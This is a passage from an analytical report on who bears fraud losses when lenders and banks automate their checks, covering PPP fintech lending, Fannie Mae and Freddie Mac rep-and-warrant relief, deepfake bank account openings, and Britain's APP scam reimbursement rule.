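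Griffin found that Square and Intuit, two well-known financial technology companies, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans even though their lending was highly automated, so automation alone doesn't explain the fraud. Both companies had established reputations and many existing customers before the pandemic, so they had more to lose from a scandal and probably already held records that helped them recognise genuine businesses. The comparison can't show which of these factors mattered more.

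In December 2022, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published an investigation of several lenders, including Kabbage, which handled more than 310,000 PPP loans. A Kabbage manager told fraud specialists they should be less careful than usual because "the risk here is not ours – it is SBA's risk." The company cut its fraud review teams by about half in mid-2020.

Bluevine, another fintech, also had a lot of fraud at first. Its partner, Celtic Bank, continuously supervised Bluevine's checks and pressed it to add new software and human reviews. Fraud then fell steeply. Celtic had the same government guarantee as other lenders, and its chief executive wanted the industry to push the SBA to accept the fraud risk. But Celtic was a federally regulated bank with a long-standing partnership to protect. It also had to report suspicious activity to the authorities, which became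 harder as fraud increased.

Some of the worst checking relied on people. Blueacorn, a company founded to arrange PPP loans, used off-the-shelf fraud software and contractors to review 1.7 million loans. Many of the contractors were friends and relatives of an executive. Reviewers said they were not trained to spot fake identity documents and were told that an application should take less than 30 seconds. Blueacorn received more than $1 billion in fees, gave almost $300 million to its owners, and spent $8.6 million, or about $5 per loan, on preventing fraud.

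The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, blames the programme's design, arguing that the full guarantee removed lenders' incentive to review applications and that the SBA itself exercised little oversight. The differences between fintechs support the first part of this argument but also show that the guarantee did not make careless lending inevitable. The 20 banks that automated could better show whether software lets through more fraud, but Howell and colleagues compared who received loans, not how many applications were false.

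### How word of an easy lender spread

Once a few people had discovered which lenders approved false applications, they could tell others. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2024), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, studied this using data on Facebook friendships between US zip codes. Among zip codes with the same rate of suspicious loans in the first round, those with more friendships in high-fraud areas saw much faster growth in suspicious loans afterwards. Living close to a high-fraud area made no difference once the researchers had accounted for friendships.

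People with similar incomes and backgrounds tend to be friends, so two connected places might have developed the same problem independently. The researchers adjusted for these similarities and found nearly the same effect when they used only friendships with distant places. They also matched more than 17,600 members of 136 public social media groups to PPP loans. Suspicious loans were much more common among members of groups that used words such as "sauce" and "method", slang for instructions for getting a fraudulent loan.

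Members also tended to borrow from whichever fintech their group discussed most. Social connections did not predict the use of the two largest traditional banks, where suspicious loans were rare, so it is less likely that friends simply preferred similar lenders. According to the House investigation, police in Florida recorded gang members recommending Womply, a company that screened applications for lenders.

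A weakness in one lender's checks could attract applicants from across the country, and each new applicant brought the lender another fee. An insurer with the same weakness would see its losses rise and have a reason to look for it, but PPP lenders' accounts showed no such losses.

### Who kept the fees and who paid for the fraud

Taxpayers bear most of the loss. When a loan was fraudulent, the government either forgave it or repaid the lender under the guarantee. It could recover the money only by pursuing the borrower or proving that the lender had acted in bad faith. Lenders earned $36.2 billion in processing fees, according to CFO Dive. Most of this was for genuine loans, but if lenders received the usual 5% on flagged loans, they earned about $3.2 billion from them.

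Some honest borrowers suffered too. American Express bought most of Kabbage's assets in October 2020 but left the PPP loans with a small spin-off company. House investigators found that this company failed to service the loans properly and had only one full-time employee working on fraud. It went bankrupt in October 2022.

The investigators sent their findings to the Justice Department, the SBA and the SBA's inspector general in December 2022, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *New Select Subcommittee Report Reveals How Fintech Companies Facilitated Fraud* (2022). The statute protected only lenders that acted in good faith, so others could still face legal action.

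In May 2024, Kabbage agreed to pay the government up to $120 million to settle claims that it had knowingly submitted false requests for loan forgiveness, guarantees and fees. *Pandemic Loans* (2024) reports that up to $63.2 million of this was for inflating tens of thousands of loans. According to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's inspector general, the government also alleged that Kabbage had set its fraud thresholds too low, relied on inadequate automated tools, employed too few reviewers and discouraged them from asking borrowers for evidence. Because the case settled, no court decided how poor a lender's checks must be before it loses the protection for good faith.

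The government may receive much less than $120 million. Coleman Report's *Kabbage Agrees to Pay $120 Million to Resolve PPP Fraud Allegations* explains that the settlement gave the government an unsecured claim in the bankruptcy, so the amount it receives depends on what assets remain. Two whistleblowers, an accountant and a former Kabbage employee, are entitled to part of any recovery. The full $120 million would be about 0.2% of the $64.2 billion in questionable loans.

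The government has also sued three former Kabbage executives, according to the Justice Department's *United States Joins Lawsuit Against Former Executives of Kabbage Inc*. This matters because a bankrupt company can't pay, but the people who ran it may have kept what they earned. The government now has ten years to bring PPP fraud cases, so at the end of 2026 it can still pursue loans from 2020 and 2021, and the loss to taxpayers is not yet final.

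Recovering money years later is harder than asking for evidence before lending it. Griffin and colleagues cite a finding by Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar that stricter document requirements for PPP loans above $150,000 in 2021 reduced fraud without unduly burdening applicants. The requirements did not apply to most loans, which were far smaller.

Congress could also have left lenders with a small share of the losses from fraud. A lender that had to bear 10% of a fraudulent $20,833 loan would lose $2,083 and keep a $1,042 fee. It would lose $1,041 overall, instead of earning $1,042 as it did under the actual rules, so a $2 check would be well worth running. The government could still have covered all losses from honest borrowers who failed to repay. But lenders might then have refused businesses that were hard to verify, including the small firms without a banking relationship that fintechs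 had helped to reach.

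## Mortgage lenders released from liability for data checked by software

Mortgage lenders in the United States usually bear the risk that borrowers have forged their documents, unlike pandemic lenders, which the government repaid even when that happened. Mortgage lenders sell many of their loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market, and promise that the information about each borrower is accurate. If it is false, the company that bought the loan can require the lender to buy it back. Both companies now give up part of this right when an approved automated service has confirmed the borrower's income, job or savings.

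### The lender's promise

Lenders call these promises representations and warranties. Under Fannie Mae's *Representations and Warranties Overview* (2020), most of them don't depend on what the lender knew. A borrower's fraud therefore puts the lender in breach of contract even if the lender checked carefully and had no reason to suspect it, which is close to strict liability. Fannie Mae can then demand that the lender buy back the loan or cover the loss.

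This exposure usually shrinks after three years. Fannie Mae's *Enforcement Relief for Breaches of Certain Representations and Warranties* (2025) releases the lender from most promises about the borrower and the property once the borrower has made the first 36 monthly payments. The borrower must be up to date at the end of that period and must have been 30 days late no more than twice and never 60 days late. A lender also gets this release if Fannie Mae reviews the whole loan file and finds it acceptable. Software validation therefore matters most for loans on which the borrower falls behind early.

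### How the software confirms an income

Lenders enter each application into Desktop Underwriter (DU), Fannie Mae's underwriting program. If DU approves the loan, the lender no longer has to promise that the borrower is creditworthy, but it still has to promise that the data it entered are accurate. The DU validation service releases the lender from part of this promise, a protection Fannie Mae markets as Day 1 Certainty.

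Fannie Mae's *DU Validation Service Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes how DU validates income. With the borrower's consent, the lender orders a report from an approved vendor, such as Equifax. The lender compares the report with the application, resolves any discrepancies and enters the income in DU. DU then gets a copy of the report directly from the vendor, calculates the income and compares the result with the lender's figure.

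The payroll data must come from a database that employers supply, according to Fannie Mae's *DU Validation Service* (2025). DU can also look for regular pay deposits in 12 months of bank transactions, or use tax records for some self-employed people.

If DU can't validate an income, the lender can still document it in the usual way but remains liable for it as usual. For example, DU validates commission only after a borrower has earned it for 24 months, but an underwriter may sometimes count it after 18. When DU fails to validate a genuine income, the borrower has to provide more paperwork and perhaps wait longer, which is much less serious than a refused insurance claim or a fraud penalty.

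### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac give up

Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2026) lists the promises that the company will not enforce:

| Validated item | Promises about the borrower | Promise about the report |
|---|---|---|
| Income | The lender calculated the income correctly | The data in the vendor's report are sound |
| Employment | The borrower still worked for the stated employer at closing | The same |
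| Assets | The borrower had enough money to cover the amount DU required | The same |

The protection covers only items DU validated, so a confirmed salary doesn't protect the lender against a false figure for a second job. The lender must also confirm that the report belongs to the right borrower, follow every instruction from DU and close the loan by a set date. For employment, that date is usually 10 days after a payroll report or 15 days after a bank report.

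The lender must also investigate anything that contradicts the data. For example, if it learns that a borrower has moved to a position without overtime, but the vendor's report still includes past overtime, it must leave the overtime out. Otherwise it loses the protection for that income, even though DU validated the higher figure.

The lender is still responsible for clear title to the home, compliance with the law and any second mortgage that the borrower concealed. But Fannie Mae releases lenders from responsibility for other hidden debts, such as car loans, on some loans that DU approves. Separate rules cover the home's value.

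Freddie Mac's counterpart is the asset and income modeler, or AIM. Freddie Mac's *AIM for Income Using Employment Data* (2025) describes similar protection for payroll data from an approved database. But when software reads the borrower's own pay slips and annual wage statements, Freddie Mac gives up only its claim against the lender over the income calculation. The lender is still responsible for the accuracy of the documents, under a rule reprinted in *Freddie Mac Guidelines*.

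This distinction gives lenders a reason to prefer records that borrowers can't edit. It has probably become more useful as AI has made false documents easier to produce. *Mortgage fraud case shows AI's fake-document risk* (Lee, 2026) describes this risk.

A payroll database offers less protection when the borrower has influence over the employer, because that employer is more likely to agree to inflate the salary record. Freddie Mac does not release lenders from liability for income paid by a family member, the seller of the home or the estate agent. Fannie Mae does not require lenders to find out whether the borrower works for a relative or someone with an interest in the sale once its DU software has validated the income.

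### When the data were fraudulent

Fraud can cancel the protection on a single loan, whether or not the lender knew about it. Fannie Mae's *Life-of-Loan Representations and Warranties* (2023) requires as proof either a court ruling or "clear and convincing evidence" that someone involved in the loan knowingly took part in a scheme to deceive. One of its examples is a borrower who borrows $10,000 from a friend for a down payment and gives the lender a forged letter calling it a gift from an uncle. Fannie Mae can make the lender repurchase that loan.

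Without proof of fraud, the lender is liable for false statements only if they affect at least three of its loans and follow a common pattern involving the same person or company. Fannie Mae also reruns each application with the true figures, and the lender has to repurchase the loan only if the result is worse. If the loan would have qualified on different terms, Fannie Mae charges the lender the difference in price instead.

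### An overstated salary

Suppose a borrower earns $60,000 a year, but her employer's payroll record shows $78,000. She buys a house for $375,000 with $75,000 of her own money and a $300,000 loan, which she couldn't have obtained on her true salary. She stops paying after 18 months. By then she owes $315,000 including unpaid interest and costs, and the house sells for $275,000 after expenses. She loses her down payment, and $40,000 of the debt remains unpaid. (All these figures are invented.)

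If a human underwriter had checked the income, the underwriter might have read her pay slips and telephoned the payroll office. Both would probably have given the same wrong figure, because they relied on the same record. The person and the software would have made a correlated error, but the $40,000 could still fall on different companies:

| What happened | Underwriter checked the income | DU validated the income |
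|---|---|---|
| A payroll clerk made a mistake and nobody noticed | Lender | Fannie Mae |
| The borrower had the record falsified, but Fannie Mae can't prove it | Lender | Fannie Mae |
| The borrower had the record falsified, and Fannie Mae can prove it | Lender | Lender |
| A clerk made a mistake, but a pay slip in the loan file showed the true salary | Lender | Lender |
| A clerk made a mistake, and the borrower defaulted after 36 good payments | Fannie Mae | Fannie Mae |

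The table assumes that Fannie Mae pursues every claim it has, that it has not already approved the loan in a full review, and that the lender can pay. If the lender has gone out of business, Fannie Mae may be left with the loss in every row.

Validation therefore protects lenders mainly against honest mistakes and fraud that nobody can prove. The borrower's incentive changes little, because she risks her down payment whichever company bears the rest of the loss. But validation may change how hard the lender looks for a false income.

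### Who is better placed to catch the error?

There is a good case for leaving the loss with Fannie Mae, which approves the vendors, receives the data directly from them and decides how DU interprets the data. Because it sees loans from many lenders, it may notice that one employer's records are often wrong even if each lender has seen only one error. It asks lenders to report suspicious data and says it uses the reports to improve its models. In Calabresi's terms, it is probably the cheapest cost avoider for a fault in a database. A lender could have done little to prevent the clerk's mistake.

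The lender, however, is closer to the borrower. A loan officer may notice that a salary seems too high for the job, and the protection weakens the lender's reason to follow up on that doubt. Suppose one validated income in 200 is badly overstated, and one in ten of those loans defaults early with a loss of $40,000. The average loss is then $20 per validated loan. A further check that costs $5 and catches half of the overstated incomes would save $10, so a lender with full liability would run it. If Fannie Mae can prove fraud in only one case out of five, the check would save a protected lender only $2, so the lender would skip it, even though it would save Fannie Mae another $8.

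A $150 check that catches 80% of the errors would save only $16, so it isn't worth running, whoever bears the loss. On these numbers, the protection does harm if it leads lenders to drop a cheap check, but not an expensive manual one. Fannie Mae could prevent that harm by adding the cheap check to DU or making it a condition of protection.

The conditions also give a lender some reason to collect fewer documents. Fannie Mae allows lenders to go on collecting pay slips for validated incomes, but a lender could lose its protection if a pay slip showed a lower figure and nobody noticed the conflict. It can avoid that risk by not requesting pay slips. The lender also doesn't have to verify a validated income again in its quality checks after closing, although doing so might reveal a weakness in a vendor's data.

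Lenders can also submit several reports on the same income. DU uses a report that fully validates the income, and if there is more than one, it picks the one that allows the most time to close the loan. This helps when one database is out of date, but DU could also choose a mistaken report over a correct one. The lender still has to resolve conflicts between the reports, but it has less to lose if the income data is wrong.

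The release covers only services that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac has approved. A lender that buys other AI software keeps the ordinary liability for the software's mistakes. *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model* (Chang, 2026) warns that such software may give different answers to the same input, which makes a decision harder to defend when the buyer of the loan demands that the lender repurchase it. The companies that collect mortgage payments also remain responsible for their AI suppliers' errors, as *Your AI Vendor Can Be Wrong, Regulators Will Still Look at You* (Barilone, 2026) argues.

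### Do validated loans perform better?

Freddie Mac tells lenders that loans made using only AIM are less likely to have defects or become delinquent, but gives no figures with the claim. Even if the claim is true, the software may not be the cause. Borrowers whose income AIM can fully assess tend to have ordinary paid jobs with good records. Self-employed people and those with several kinds of income more often need a manual check, and their loans might default more often even if every document were accurate.

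Repurchase counts would be a poor measure of accuracy. Fannie Mae does not demand a repurchase when a validated income turns out to be wrong, unless the lender broke the conditions or one of the lasting promises applies. Repurchases could therefore fall even if the number of false incomes stayed the same or rose. A better test would take validated and manually checked loans made to similar borrowers and check a random sample of each against tax records. The companies could then publish each group's share of overstated incomes and early default rate.

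A Freddie Mac executive estimated that automation could save lenders up to $400 when they assess a self-employed borrower, according to National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac rolls out rep and warrant relief for self-employed income*. That is 20 times the average loss from overstated income in the example above. If the true figures were similar, automation could be worthwhile even with some additional fraud, but the lender would keep the savings while Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bore much of the loss.

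### Looking for fraud after the sale

Fannie Mae has also begun its own AI search for fraud. In May 2025, it announced a Crime Detection Unit that uses software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to find suspicious patterns across millions of datasets (Fannie Mae, 2025). It predicted that the unit would save the housing market millions of dollars but reported no results. The work began with loans on apartment buildings, according to MPA's *Fannie Mae partnership with Palantir will use AI technology*. Bloomberg Government's *Pulte Says Cook Allegation Part of Wide Mortgage-Fraud Crackdown* (2025) reports that by August, Bill Pulte, then chairman of Fannie Mae and head of its regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), was describing a search across the company's loan data.

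The regulator has become more active too. By early September 2026 it had barred 51 people from working with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that year, the most in any calendar year (Martinez, 2026, *Pulte, FHFA fraud crackdown heightens counterparty vetting risks*). Like the insurers' fraud totals, this number can't show whether fraud has grown or what the AI has contributed. *FHFA seeks power to sue for mortgage fraud* (Nunes, 2026) reports that the agency has also asked Congress for wider oversight of the outside companies that serve Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These could include payroll data vendors, depending on how Congress defines them.

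Better detection could move some losses back to lenders without any change in the rules, because lenders lose their protection when Fannie Mae can prove fraud. In the earlier example, a protected lender saved only $2 from a $5 check because Fannie Mae could prove fraud in one case out of five. If AI raised that to three cases out of five, the lender would save $6, more than the check costs, and would again have a reason to run it.

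## Opening a bank account without meeting anyone

Banks used to check a new customer's identity at a branch, where an employee compared the customer with their passport photo. Many banks now let people open an account from a phone, and software makes the comparison. Fraudsters who fool the software can open an account in someone else's name and use it to receive stolen money. Much of the loss then falls on people who never dealt with that bank.

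### From a passport photograph to an account

The applicant first photographs a passport or identity card. Software reads the details and checks for signs of forgery. The applicant then takes a selfie or a short video, and a liveness test checks whether a real person is in front of the camera, for example by asking them to turn their head. Another program compares the face with the photograph on the document. The bank may also look the applicant up in credit records, sanctions lists and registers of known fraudsters. It then opens the account, rejects the application, or passes it to an employee.

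The face match and the liveness test check different things. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud* explains that a match shows only that two faces are consistent, and that an artificial selfie can be consistent with the photo in a stolen passport. A bank with a good face match but a poor liveness test is therefore easy to fool.

A photograph of a document is also weaker evidence than the document itself. *Beyond frictionless KYC*, by Keesing Technologies, which sells document checks, points out that passports have security features meant to be checked by tilting and touching the passport. Some banks read the passport's chip, which can confirm that a government issued the data. But the chip can't show that the person holding the passport is its owner, and reading it adds little if the bank accepts a weaker check whenever the chip doesn't respond.

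Biometric Update's *ABN Amro banking customers can confirm ID with a selfie* reports that when the Dutch bank ABN AMRO began opening accounts by phone, it asked applicants for a selfie, photographs of an identity document and a one-cent transfer. The transfer suggests that another bank has already checked the applicant, but this doesn't help if that bank also accepted a false identity.

### How a false face gets through

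The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes the usual attack. A fraudster obtains a stolen or generated identity document, uses face-swapping software to make a picture or video that matches it, and feeds the result into the identity check in place of the camera feed. This last step is called an injection attack. An older method is to hold a photograph, screen or mask up to the camera.

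Fake documents are easy to find. Help Net Security's *Seized VerifTools servers expose 915,655 fake IDs, 8 arrested* reports that one website for them had 636,847 registered users between 2021 and 2025. Dutch police arrested eight suspected users in April 2026. More arrests may follow in the Netherlands and elsewhere, but so far the typical user has faced little risk of arrest.

Convincing live video is harder to produce. The World Economic Forum reviewed 17 face-swapping tools discussed or advertised online between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five could swap faces in real time, and only three of those could send the result straight into an identity check. These counts come from the tools' documentation and websites, not from tests. The review also covered eight tools that replace a camera's feed. Most struggled to keep up with unpredictable prompts, and such tools generally failed against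 modern checks built into an app.

The World Economic Forum concluded that the tools had limited ability to beat advanced checks, but expected this to change soon. Its sample is now more than a year and a half old, so today's tools are probably better. Banks may also be slow to catch up. Companies have to review and test a new defence before they can use it, according to a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025).

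Standards have begun to cover injected video. According to iProov (2026), which sells liveness tests, the 2025 revision of the American government's digital identity guidelines, NIST SP 800-63-4, requires systems to detect injection attacks at higher levels of assurance. The guidelines are for federal agencies, so a private bank doesn't have to follow them unless a regulator or contract requires it. A European specification, CEN/TS 18099, gives laboratories a way to test how well a product resists injection attacks, though a result covers only the attacks that the laboratory tried.

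### How often fraudsters succeed

One of the few national counts comes from Italy. Panetta (2025), speaking as governor of the Bank of Italy, reports in *Finance and innovation for the future of the economy* that fraudsters used deepfakes or false identities to open about 250 accounts online in 2024. That was one in 2,000 of the 500,000 new accounts. CERTFin, which collects data on cybercrime against Italian financial firms, had recorded no such cases in 2023.

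Slides from ABI Eventi, which organises events for the Italian banking association, report a 125% rise in accounts opened through identity theft. Like the insurers' fraud totals, this figure includes only detected cases.

According to iProov, Hong Kong police arrested eight people in April 2025 over 44 bank account applications made with 21 stolen identity cards. The group had merged their own faces with the photographs on the cards, and about 30 applications succeeded, so the banks stopped only about a third. At that rate, two independent applications with the same card would produce at least one account about 90% of the time. A single group that police caught may not be typical, but such fraudsters lose very little when a bank refuses them, so they can keep trying.

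Vendors publish more dramatic figures, such as iProov's report that injection attacks on iOS rose by 1,151% in a year. It is hard to estimate losses from this percentage without knowing the starting number of attacks and the share that succeeded.

### Forty-six accounts at ABN AMRO

DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) describes how a man used altered pictures of his own face to open accounts at ABN AMRO in other people's names. Some of the identity documents came from social media. Others came from people who had answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent the copy of their passport or identity card that the advertiser asked for.

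The scheme ran for months, until one application paired a woman's document with a selfie of a man. According to Brightside, a human reviewer noticed the mismatch after the software missed it. It was an obvious mismatch, so the case is weak evidence that people would catch a better forgery.

The bank's errors were almost certainly correlated. If its check had an independent 10% chance of catching each altered selfie, the chance that 46 in a row would get through was less than 1%. The man probably found a method that nearly always worked, although he could have made other applications that the bank refused.

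In June 2026, a court in Amsterdam sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that criminals used the 47 accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades the victim to move their money.

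The compensation comes to about €280 per account. If one in 2,000 new accounts is fake, as in Italy, an extra test that caught them all would save the bank about 14 cents per application. A bank that considered only this loss would not pay €2 for the test. But if each fake account also received €10,000 from scam victims (an invented figure), the test would prevent €5 of harm per application. This estimate is crude because it combines a Dutch award with an Italian rate, and the award may not cover all of the bank's costs. Still, a bank's own losses seem to give it only a weak reason to improve its checks.

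### Monzo and the residents of Buckingham Palace

A bank can learn little from even a perfect face match about what a customer plans to do. Monzo, an app-based British bank, grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later, a net gain of nearly 3,600 a day. In July 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, fined it £21.1 million for weak controls against financial crime. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) concerns gaps in what Monzo found out about its customers rather than the use of altered faces.

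Monzo compared each applicant's video selfie and date of birth with a photo identity document. Until early 2019, it also required the applicant's name, date of birth and address to match credit agency records. After that, it checked only that the address had a British postcode, and people opened accounts using the addresses of Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street and Monzo's own business premises. For much of this time, Monzo advertised on its website that it did not check addresses. It also let customers make payments before a card had reached the address they gave.

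Monzo dropped the address check because about 20% of its existing customers had failed it, and the bank concluded that failure was a poor sign of criminal intent. But 47% of the customers it considered higher-risk had failed, so customers who failed were more than twice as likely as average to be higher-risk. If 2% of all customers were higher-risk (an invented figure), refusing everyone who failed would have turned away about 20 other people for each higher-risk customer. Monzo could instead have asked those who failed for other proof of address. The FCA accepted that guidance at the time did not require an address check, but without one Monzo couldn't enforce its own policy of serving only British residents.

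Monzo also did not ask new customers about their occupation or how they planned to use the account. It rated personal customers as "No Identified Risk" by default and relied on software to spot suspicious transactions later. Unusual payments are hard to recognise if the bank doesn't know what is usual for a customer. In the first half of 2019, 45% of the software's alerts ended as "undecided".

A shared database could have helped. In August 2018, Monzo compared a random sample of 69,685 customers with the records of Cifas, a British fraud prevention service. Other Cifas members had flagged 8.72% of them, or about 6,100 people. Monzo did not add a Cifas check for new customers until July 2020. It later reviewed 217,000 customers and ended its relationship with 44,163 of them.

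From August 2020, the FCA barred Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers. Technical flaws and human errors led the bank to open 33,039 accounts in breach of these restrictions by June 2022. The FCA calculated a separate penalty for each period:

| Step | Weak controls, October 2018 to August 2020 | Breached restrictions, August 2020 to June 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant revenue | £107.4m | £4.5m | £111.8m |
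| 15% of revenue, for seriousness | £16.1m | £0.7m | £16.8m |
| 20% increase, partly for ignoring earlier warnings | £19.3m | £0.8m | £20.1m |
| £10m increase, for deterrence | £19.3m | £10.8m | £30.1m |
| 30% discount, for settling early | £13.5m | £7.6m | £21.1m |

The FCA added the £10 million because £0.8 million would not deter a bank of Monzo's size, and because regulators were unlikely to detect such breaches. The second reason follows Becker's argument that a low chance of detection calls for a larger penalty. The final penalty was 170% of the relevant revenue for the second period, but only 13% for the first. A bank that had foreseen the first penalty in 2018 might still have chosen fast growth.

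### When a vendor does the check

Many banks buy their face checks from specialist companies, but the bank keeps the legal duty to know its customers. Monzo, for example, relied on an outside provider to identify politicians and others in positions open to corruption. The FCA criticised Monzo, not the provider, because the bank had no definition of such people of its own by which to judge the provider's alerts.

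The duty also continues after the account opens. In July 2026, the Dutch central bank, DNB, fined ABN AMRO €8.5 million for poor monitoring of high-risk customers, in a case separate from the deepfake accounts. DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan ABN AMRO Bank* (2026) describes one customer who received about €300,000 from his own company and withdrew it in cash before the bank began to investigate. Such monitoring can limit the damage from a false accept, because a fake account is of little use to a fraudster who can't move money through it.

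A contract can often shift only a little of the bank's loss to the vendor. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses, which may include regulatory fines. If a bank pays €2 for each of 500,000 checks a year, the cap would be €1 million. If 250 fake accounts cost the bank €280 each, its €70,000 loss would be well below the cap, but a fine as large as Monzo's would be more than twenty times the cap.

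The bank would also have to show that the vendor broke a promise. A vendor that promised to run a test, but not to catch every fake, may owe nothing when one gets through. If any banks have recovered such losses, it may well have been through private settlements, so other banks couldn't use those cases to judge their own chances.

The vendor can probably prevent losses from weaknesses in its own software more cheaply than anyone else can. The World Economic Forum advises banks to require certain defences in their contracts and to tell vendors about confirmed frauds. A bank could also make the vendor pay a fixed sum for each fake account. That would give the vendor a stronger reason to look for weaknesses, but also a reason to reject honest applicants more often, unless it had to pay for wrongful rejections too.

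### The people whose names and money fraudsters use

Someone who sent their passport to a fake landlord may learn about a bank account opened in their name only when the police ask about money that passed through it. They then have to show that they didn't open it, even though the bank's file contains their real passport and a selfie that looks like them. If the bank has reported the account to a shared fraud database, other banks may turn them away.

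Scam victims can lose their savings. According to the Italian slides, the legitimate customer made the payment in 82% of successful fraudulent transactions. Scammers need accounts to receive that money. The FCA cites outside data suggesting that by August 2020, Monzo was receiving a larger share of reported fraudulent payments than its share of British current accounts. Not all the receiving accounts had false owners, because some real customers let criminals use theirs.

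Victims often have little claim against their own bank. One Dutch woman moved her entire balance from ABN AMRO to an account at ING after a caller pretended to work for Geldmaat, which runs cash machines. Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, ruled that she had authorised the payment and rejected her claim against ABN AMRO. Britain, by contrast, now requires banks to repay many scam victims.

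The bank that opened the receiving account had an earlier chance to prevent the loss. In July 2026, a Dutch court allowed a collective claim against several such banks to proceed (Rechtspraak, 2026). The claimants argue that the banks ignored warning signs and should have refused or blocked accounts for certain escrow foundations, which hold money for others. The court has not yet ruled whether the banks are liable. The case doesn't involve false faces, but a victory for the claimants could make banks more careful about whom they accept.

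### Honest applicants who fail the check

Opening accounts remotely has helped many honest people. Panetta reports that the share of Italian households with a current account grew even as banks closed branches, and that online accounts were 70% cheaper than traditional ones in 2023.

Stricter checks could exclude some of these customers. The World Economic Forum lists flicker, odd lighting and delayed responses among the signs of a false video. A real person with an old phone, a weak connection or a disability that slows their movements may show some of the same signs. Young people and recent immigrants may also fail a credit record check because they have never borrowed.

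If 250 of 500,000 applicants are fake, a new test that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would stop 225 fakes and about 5,000 honest applicants. Of all the applicants it stopped, 96% would be honest.

Keesing Technologies recommends that whenever a person opens an account, someone at a branch or a partner's premises physically check the original document. At an assumed €20 per check, this would cost €10 million for 500,000 applicants. Offering the check only to the 5,200 or so people who failed the test would cost about €104,000, or 21 cents for each of the 500,000 applicants, though the trip would still be a burden for anyone who lives far from the nearest office. A bank would save the €104,000 if it refused everyone who failed the test.

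A failed check can also have lasting consequences. In another Dutch dispute, a customer did not meet ABN AMRO's requests for information, so the bank could not complete its checks and put his details on an internal list. Kifid (2026) rejected his demand that the bank remove them. That customer knew which requests he had not met, but someone whose real face the software flags as artificial may not know what went wrong. The World Economic Forum recommends that vendors attach a short reason to each result so that reviewers can handle appeals faster.

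## Britain's rule that banks repay scam victims

A scammer who persuades a bank's customer to make a payment doesn't have to fool the bank's identity checks. The customer logs in with the right password on their usual phone, and the software correctly confirms that the account holder approved the payment. British banks call this an authorised push payment (APP) scam. They already had to refund most payments made by thieves using stolen details, but no general rule required them to refund payments customers made themselves. Since October 2024, they have had to repay most APP scam victims too, and the bank that received the money covers half the cost.

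### Who bore the loss before

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which made the rule, commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to find out whether it worked. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that British consumers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023.

Banks had one automated check aimed at such payments, Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. It can expose a scammer who poses as the customer's builder and sends new account details, but it can't help someone who has agreed to pay a stranger for a car that doesn't exist.

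From May 2019, banks could join a voluntary code. Members agreed to repay scammed customers, with exceptions such as when the customer had ignored a warning. By 2022 the code covered about 90% of relevant payments. In 2023, members repaid 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms repaid 17% (excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee). The bank that received the money generally paid nothing, even though it had opened the account the scammer used.

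### What the rule requires

The rule took effect on 7 October 2024. It protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities that send money between British accounts through Faster Payments, the system for near-instant transfers. The Bank of England made similar rules for CHAPS, which handles large payments. The rule does not cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, transfers between two accounts at the same bank or ordinary disputes over goods. It also excludes most transfers to another account in the victim's own name.

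The customer's bank must repay up to £85,000 per claim within five business days. It can pause the deadline to gather information, but must decide by the 35th business day. The receiving bank then contributes half. The customer's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100.

A bank can refuse to repay a customer who was grossly negligent, which means far more careless than someone who makes an ordinary mistake. Frontier Economics lists four possible failures: ignoring a clear warning, reporting the scam late, not answering the bank's reasonable questions, and refusing to involve the police. Neither this exception nor the excess applies to customers whose vulnerability made it materially harder to protect themselves.

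Suppose a caller who claims to work for a customer's bank persuades her to move £10,000 to an account at another bank, and nobody recovers the money:

| | Customer loses | Her bank loses | Receiving bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, bank outside the code refuses | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Before, bank in the code repays | £0 | £10,000 | £0 |
| After, no excess | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| After, £100 excess | £100 | £4,950 | £4,950 |
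| After, customer grossly negligent | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |

The rule changes the receiving bank's incentives most. In the earlier example based on Dutch and Italian figures, an extra identity test cost €2 per new customer and prevented €5 of harm to scam victims, but saved the bank only 14 cents. If the bank had to cover half of the victims' losses, the test would save it another €2.50 and be worth running.

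For a bank that already repaid its customers under the code, the rule halves the cost of each scam payment its customers send but adds a new cost for each one the bank receives. If the saving equals the new cost, the bank's total bill stays the same.

### How much victims get back

Three measures give different answers:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Losses counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSR | No comparable figure | 88% | Claims that banks accept at least in part |
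| Frontier Economics | 54% | 65% | Confirmed scams over Faster Payments, including some that the rule excludes |
| UK Finance, the banks' trade body | 68% in 2023, 61% in 2024 | 64% in 2025 | Scam claims on personal accounts |

The 88% comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) and represents £316 million over the first 18 months. Customers made about 438,300 claims in that time, and banks treated 301,500 of them as reimbursable. The percentage covers only those 301,500, so a bank could wrongly reject half its claims and still report a high figure.

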